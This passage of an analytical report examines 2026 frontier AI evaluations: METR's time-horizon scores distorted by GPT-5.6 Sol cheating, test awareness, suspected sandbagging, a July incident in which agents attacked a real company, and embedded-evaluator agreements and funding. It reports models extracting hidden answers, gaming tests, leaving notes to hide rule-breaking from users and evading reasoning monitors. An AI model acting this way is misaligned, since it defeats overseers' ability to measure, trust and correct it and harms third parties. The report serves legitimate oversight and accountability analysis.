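where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours are the time a person would need. They are not how long the model can keep running, a confusion that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against.

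METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it used trial submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. These same attempts give a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With k at 1 and no other data, the formula gives horizons of about 11, 32 and 64 hours for these rates.

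For Sol the spread was wider:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. For the lowest figure, every task on which Sol cheated counts as a failure, though Sol might have completed some of them honestly. That figure also depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model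 cheats.

Sampling error aside, Sol's true horizon should lie between the lowest and highest figures if METR caught every cheat. Those two figures differ by a factor of more than 20. The standard figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgment, but the conclusion depended little on METR's own test. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

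### Test awareness, scarce tasks and real work

In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI later saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it, so counting explicit remarks gives only a minimum estimate of test awareness.

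thezvi also suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of biological risk. Outside evaluators disagreed about those. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the earlier model and SecureBio found some gains and some losses, while two leading experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Sandbagging would explain the pattern, but so would differences between the tests.

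When a model can tell it is being tested, good results are hard to interpret. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives self-reported rates of 48% for Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for Astra. OpenAI may have trained the fault away, but the test resembles the year's most publicised AI incident, and a model that is good at spotting tests might well spot this one. Awareness of a test does not reliably improve behaviour either. The July agents knew they were taking a test and attacked a real company to beat it.

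METR's trouble with Sol came partly from a shortage of long tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, and there are few left that the newest models cannot do. The method seems reasonably stable lower on the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Estimates near the top are less stable. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR insisted that the Opus 4.6 estimate was "extremely noisy".

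Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. One person would need nearly seven working weeks to complete a 270-hour task, and METR would have to pay for that work just to learn how long the task takes. METR could instead estimate the time, which would save money but add another source of error.

Even a precise horizon might not apply to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin first cites differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

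OpenAI's internal figures support part of this. A model with an 11.3-hour horizon ought to succeed on more than half of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 35% of such research tasks in October, even though it had stronger models than Sol by then. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. But the 35% was up from 13% in March. Performance on benchmarks and on real work is improving, though at different rates, so "almost nothing" is too strong.

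Safety evaluations can also err by underestimating what agents can do. METR's time-horizon tasks measure agents one at a time, but the July agents got furthest by working together. A test of single agents would have understated the group's abilities.

Evaluators have begun to broaden their tests. METR's November update included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work was needed.

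### Inspection during training

If tests before release are this limited, evaluators could start inspecting models during training. The July attack supports this quite strongly. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour behind it had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. Several people at the company told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A test before release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. METR had argued in June that such tests cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

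Access would not have been enough, however. OpenAI's own staff had access, and they missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, then approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were in contact again. An outsider with no experiment to finish might have raised the alarm sooner, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to act on the warning.

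A fairly simple audit might have done more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, an auditor who asked which safeguards were switched on during research could have found the gap without reading any transcripts. The outside investigators did not test OpenAI's claim, though they think Sol's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

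Reading the transcripts is much harder. Three people with $400,000 worth of computing could not review about a week of agent activity without relying on a model they did not fully trust. An inspector following a whole training programme would have to review far more material, as it was produced. Inspection also works best when a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing reasonably well. In some of OpenAI's tests, thezvi reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

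The public may not be able to check inspectors' findings, either. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's speed-up.

METR would like future investigations to go deeper than the one in July and examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have editorial independence and the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies will not grant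 this voluntarily, the commenter suggests considering a legal requirement for serious incidents.

In June METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and passed on what it saw. The attack two weeks later weakened that reassurance. METR had also warned that it might worry more if later models behaved much better, since they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Astra's 0% raises this worry. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI has since agreed to take would need to see how the misbehaviour changed during training to find out whether OpenAI removed it or taught the model to conceal it.

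## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training only if their agreements let them see the training records and question the people who ran the training. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had roughly this level of access. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November, and many AI safety researchers think these fall well short of what Altman promised.

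The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as Reuters reported them, with OpenAI's terms for two of its four evaluators. Most of the OpenAI details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press coverage of the two announcements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
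|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI approves |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | About that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data and training records for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
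| Staff they may speak to | No terms reported | Those OpenAI has approved | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees say | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may dispute them in public | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

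### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's six people have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Of the three exclusions from that access, customer data probably matters least for studying misalignment inside the company. Legal privilege could matter more, because companies often have their lawyers direct the inquiry after a security breach, which can make its conclusions privileged. METR might therefore be unable to read the fullest internal account of an incident.

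A model's architecture, the design of its network, affects how easily evaluators can monitor it. Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, and some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but it could not check the design.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those at the highest level have employee-like access and much the same publication rights as those at the middle level.

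SecureBio, the biology evaluator, is at the lowest level. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. In September, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

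Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic has that control at the lowest level of access. There is a reasonable case for starting a new evaluator with a small job. However, Anthropic also decides who moves up, so an evaluator hoping for better access has some reason to avoid a first report that is awkward for the company.

### The dispute over editorial control

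These terms followed a difficult negotiation. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with at least some evaluators.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, which is plausible because METR now has agreements with both companies. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A ban on simultaneous work would protect secrets, but it would also prevent any one person from comparing the two companies directly, and a shared limit on pace would need such comparisons.

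Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

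It is hard to redact only trade secrets. A record of what a reinforcement learning run rewarded may show both why a model is good at coding, which a competitor would like to know, and why it cheats. A person with experience of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments.

Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

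METR's October proposal for assessing alignment is more demanding. It aims to work out the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR would ideally want the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

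OpenAI made some concessions to outside evaluators over the year. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely through an API and could not publish without OpenAI's approval. The November agreements bring evaluators on site and let OpenAI request redactions, a weaker power than approving the whole text.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

Apollo has the broadest question, which is whether models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls around them. During training, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI published the finding.

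Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For this, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the model's reasoning and rewards where available, and the ability to question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints can show when a change in behaviour began, which a test of the finished model would not. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for.

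OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans one report on training and another on tests, internal deployment and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than METR proposed. The two have agreed only provisionally on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

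Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models, to assess how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Its staff start in early December and take no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

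Under its terms, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the one behind most of the July attack, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it from the unredacted report, but Transluce could not tell the public.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will use its tools to monitor training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi likens this to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its main job is to help those researchers rather than check on them for the public.

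OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it may not publish the claim based only on the engineer's statement.

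The rule is partly sensible, because employees can be wrong and a report shouldn't repeat office rumours. However, employees are most useful on matters that nobody wrote down, and these are often impossible to prove independently. Under Apollo's terms, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before reporting what staff told them about earlier unauthorised message boards.

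OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that interviews are how outsiders discover their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and request an official statement about things they have learned informally.

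Employees may have another reason to be cautious, since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack. According to thezvi, the company said they had shared information inappropriately while working with an outside safety organisation. The three say the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

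These accounts mostly concern different things, so the researchers could be right that the evaluator programme is weak even if they broke a rule and OpenAI had grounds to dismiss them. thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they could discourage others from speaking. That seems likely, since an employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem will know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders were dismissed.

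### Is this employee-like access?

For METR at Anthropic, the answer is mostly yes. The six have about the same access as the staff who do similar work, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The main reservations are the three exclusions and that only one organisation has these terms.

Transluce writes that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Unlike employees, its evaluators leave after six weeks and need permission to talk to OpenAI staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.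 thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each evaluator. The criticism is sound, but the programme is still a large improvement on the summer's arrangements. Six Apollo staff working full time for four months would put in about 500 days, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a combined 18 days on site.

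In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo argued that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Its reasons were that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor long before release, and that the danger also depends on things no model test covers, such as whether the company monitors every deployment. Apollo then accepted OpenAI's narrower terms as a first step.

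By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during talks. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagree.

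With access to a single run, Apollo could study whether training rewarded subversion and, to some extent, whether the model's reasoning revealed it. To establish that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need the records of what models did in the company's daily work.

Even with those records the claim would be hard to support. Suppose Apollo reads n transcripts chosen at random from all internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If a share p of all transcripts contained one, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest share that Apollo could not rule out with 95% confidence, which is roughly

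p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean transcripts, Apollo could say that fewer than about one in a thousand contained an attempt at subversion. If OpenAI's agents had produced a million transcripts in that period, up to about a thousand of them could still contain one. This holds only if Apollo can recognise subversion and the sample is random. The first batch of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation was not a random sample.

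Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo "will probably have to report" (in translation) that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be worth publishing if Apollo explained which missing evidence prevented a conclusion, which its agreement allows it to do.

A more serious gap for pacing is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Amodei's plan, such checks were a central reason for embedding evaluators. METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices could cover them there. At OpenAI, METR might learn a lot about one training run without being able to tell whether the company had kept to an agreed pace overall.

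### First findings

METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is the most consequential result so far, despite heavy redaction. According to Boise State Public Radio, METR's report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement.

METR has also reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its reviews of the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the chapter on automated research on 5 November. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so these reviews may not have depended on the new access.

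The clearest findings at OpenAI came before the November agreements. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past the company's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents. In October, METR reported that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. In March, one METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic and found several vulnerabilities there.

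These exercises support the case for narrow assessments. The evaluators had a well-defined target and could show that an attack worked, so they did not need a representative sample of the company's records or a theory of the model's motives. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors could be just as productive, though finding a weakness in a monitor does not show whether a model has already exploited it.

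Results from the new agreements will take longer. If Transluce keeps to its schedule, its six weeks on site will end in January 2027. Apollo's final report has no announced date.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, federal examiners have long worked on site at the largest banks. The two roles are similar in their daily work. Bank examiners and embedded evaluators both sit among the people they examine, so they can notice problems before a formal report is due, but they also risk adopting their hosts' point of view.

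Their powers are very different. The law allows examiners of national banks to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank does not choose its supervisor or decide when it leaves. If examiners find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them, fine the bank and, in some cases, remove its executives.

METR's six staff at Anthropic and Apollo's six at OpenAI can do none of this. If a company refuses them a document, they can ask again, appeal to someone more senior and eventually make the refusal public. They cannot stop a training run, and they depend on the company for their next invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's caution in drafting their August report is an example.

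Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential by law, embedded evaluators can publish what they find. Secrecy is less of a problem for examiners because their agency can act on their findings. An embedded evaluator's influence comes almost entirely from publishing. Rules on redaction and attestation therefore do more damage here than they would in banking, because a finding that an evaluator cannot publish may have no effect.

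Legal powers don't guarantee that overseers get problems fixed, either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

In these agreements, the board committee that will receive Transluce's full report comes closest to being a supervisor with authority. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company. Under Transluce's terms, no government agency has a right to the full report.

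## Who pays the evaluator, and whether it matters

Anthropic pays Accenture, Faculty's owner, for embedded evaluation, but does not pay METR. The best direct evidence on whether being paid by the company under evaluation affects an evaluator's findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

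### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of highly polluting plants in 1996. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

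The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed in five ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor.
3. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
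4. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
5. In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. They found 56% of those readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors often reported figures just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant without drawing attention to it. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Under the new system, the overall gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

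Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. Better firms joining the new system therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, since the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant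 exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks, because the plants got all of these together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as it began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker because the bonus was introduced for every plant in the new system at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant that can pick its auditor will look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays, and an auditor on a higher fee can keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody checks.

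### Credit ratings and the value of a reputation

Gujarat had dozens of small audit firms, few of which had much reputation to lose. In credit ratings, by contrast, a handful of large, well-known agencies dominate the market. A company issuing bonds usually pays for the rating that investors will rely on. If an agency misled investors too often, its ratings would eventually become worthless, so one might expect concern for its reputation to keep it honest.

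Reputation doesn't seem to be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, examined one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

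Nobody assigned payers at random in these studies, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment. They still count against the idea that reputation would make it safe for a few respected AI evaluators to take fees from the companies they judge.

### METR's donors and Accenture's fee

METR relies on donations. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. One early source was the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative that raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also lists among its supporters foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Pew, and individuals from the trading firm Jane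 Street.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing to run the companies' models. This benefits METR, though an evaluator could hardly test the models without some free computing.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation for evaluators, on the model of larger and better-established industries. Donations can stop, and a field that depends on them may stay small.

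Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It justifies this by the urgency of the work, but it conceded in its announcement of the deal that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Some critics have mistaken this investment for a fee. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period.

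Anthropic and Accenture were also business partners already. In December 2025 they announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. The researchers' open letter of September 2026 sets three minimum conditions for evaluators: they should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no other significant business with them, and should take no payment or other reward that depends on what they find. Unless the partnership has ended or is much smaller than announced, Accenture fails the second condition.

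Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different test: evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass that test more easily, because its revenue is around $70 billion a year and Anthropic can account for only a small part of it. But a consultancy that sells services built on Claude has reasons well beyond an evaluation fee to keep Anthropic happy. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would reduce its dependence on any one of them but also give it more commercial relationships to protect.

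The letter's third condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report but seems to allow a flat fee from the company. In Gujarat, even an auditor on a flat fee would have had a reason to be lenient, because the plant decided whom to hire the next year. The condition covers that incentive only if "other reward" includes the next contract.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of their claims hold up better than others.

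Some doubts about METR's independence concern its origins. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano ran, and its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Christiano also wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports. These links are weak evidence of METR's loyalties today, because METR has since left Christiano's organisation and his own formal tie is now to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

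The best-documented claim is about friendships, because METR disclosed them itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

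The claim about donors is the most serious and the least well supported. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleges that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR. The money supposedly passes through Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without verifying it.

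Moskovitz confirms part of the story, saying that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. A payment to METR remains unconfirmed. The American Conservative states that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, but METR's published donor list includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy did recommend about $1.5 million in grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR's team. The donor list also includes "many others" and several pooled funds without naming the people behind them, so it doesn't rule out an indirect link.

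Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. He has publicly disclosed the marriage, which ties Anthropic closely to Open Philanthropy's history but is not evidence of a tie to METR unless Open Philanthropy pays METR.

METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses in its reports any that remain. But its stated ban on donations covers employees of frontier developers, not foundations that own shares in them. METR could answer much of the criticism by extending the ban to large shareholders, or by naming any donor with a substantial stake in a company it assesses.

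There is no evidence so far that these ties have changed a finding. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and donors who worry about AI would presumably want METR to find problems. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Those objections are harder to answer, and they would apply even if nobody at METR had friends at Anthropic.

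### Changing who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company to invite it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that being unpaid isn't enough if an auditor has to worry about the consequences of an unfavourable report. METR, for example, doesn't charge Anthropic a fee, but Anthropic still chose it as an evaluator.

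A pooled fund would have the same limitation. If every developer paid into one fund, no evaluator would have to bill the company it was judging, which would make Accenture's position much more comfortable. But if companies still chose their evaluators, they could shop around for a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. The developers would also need to stay out of running the fund, or the evaluators would answer to them as a group.

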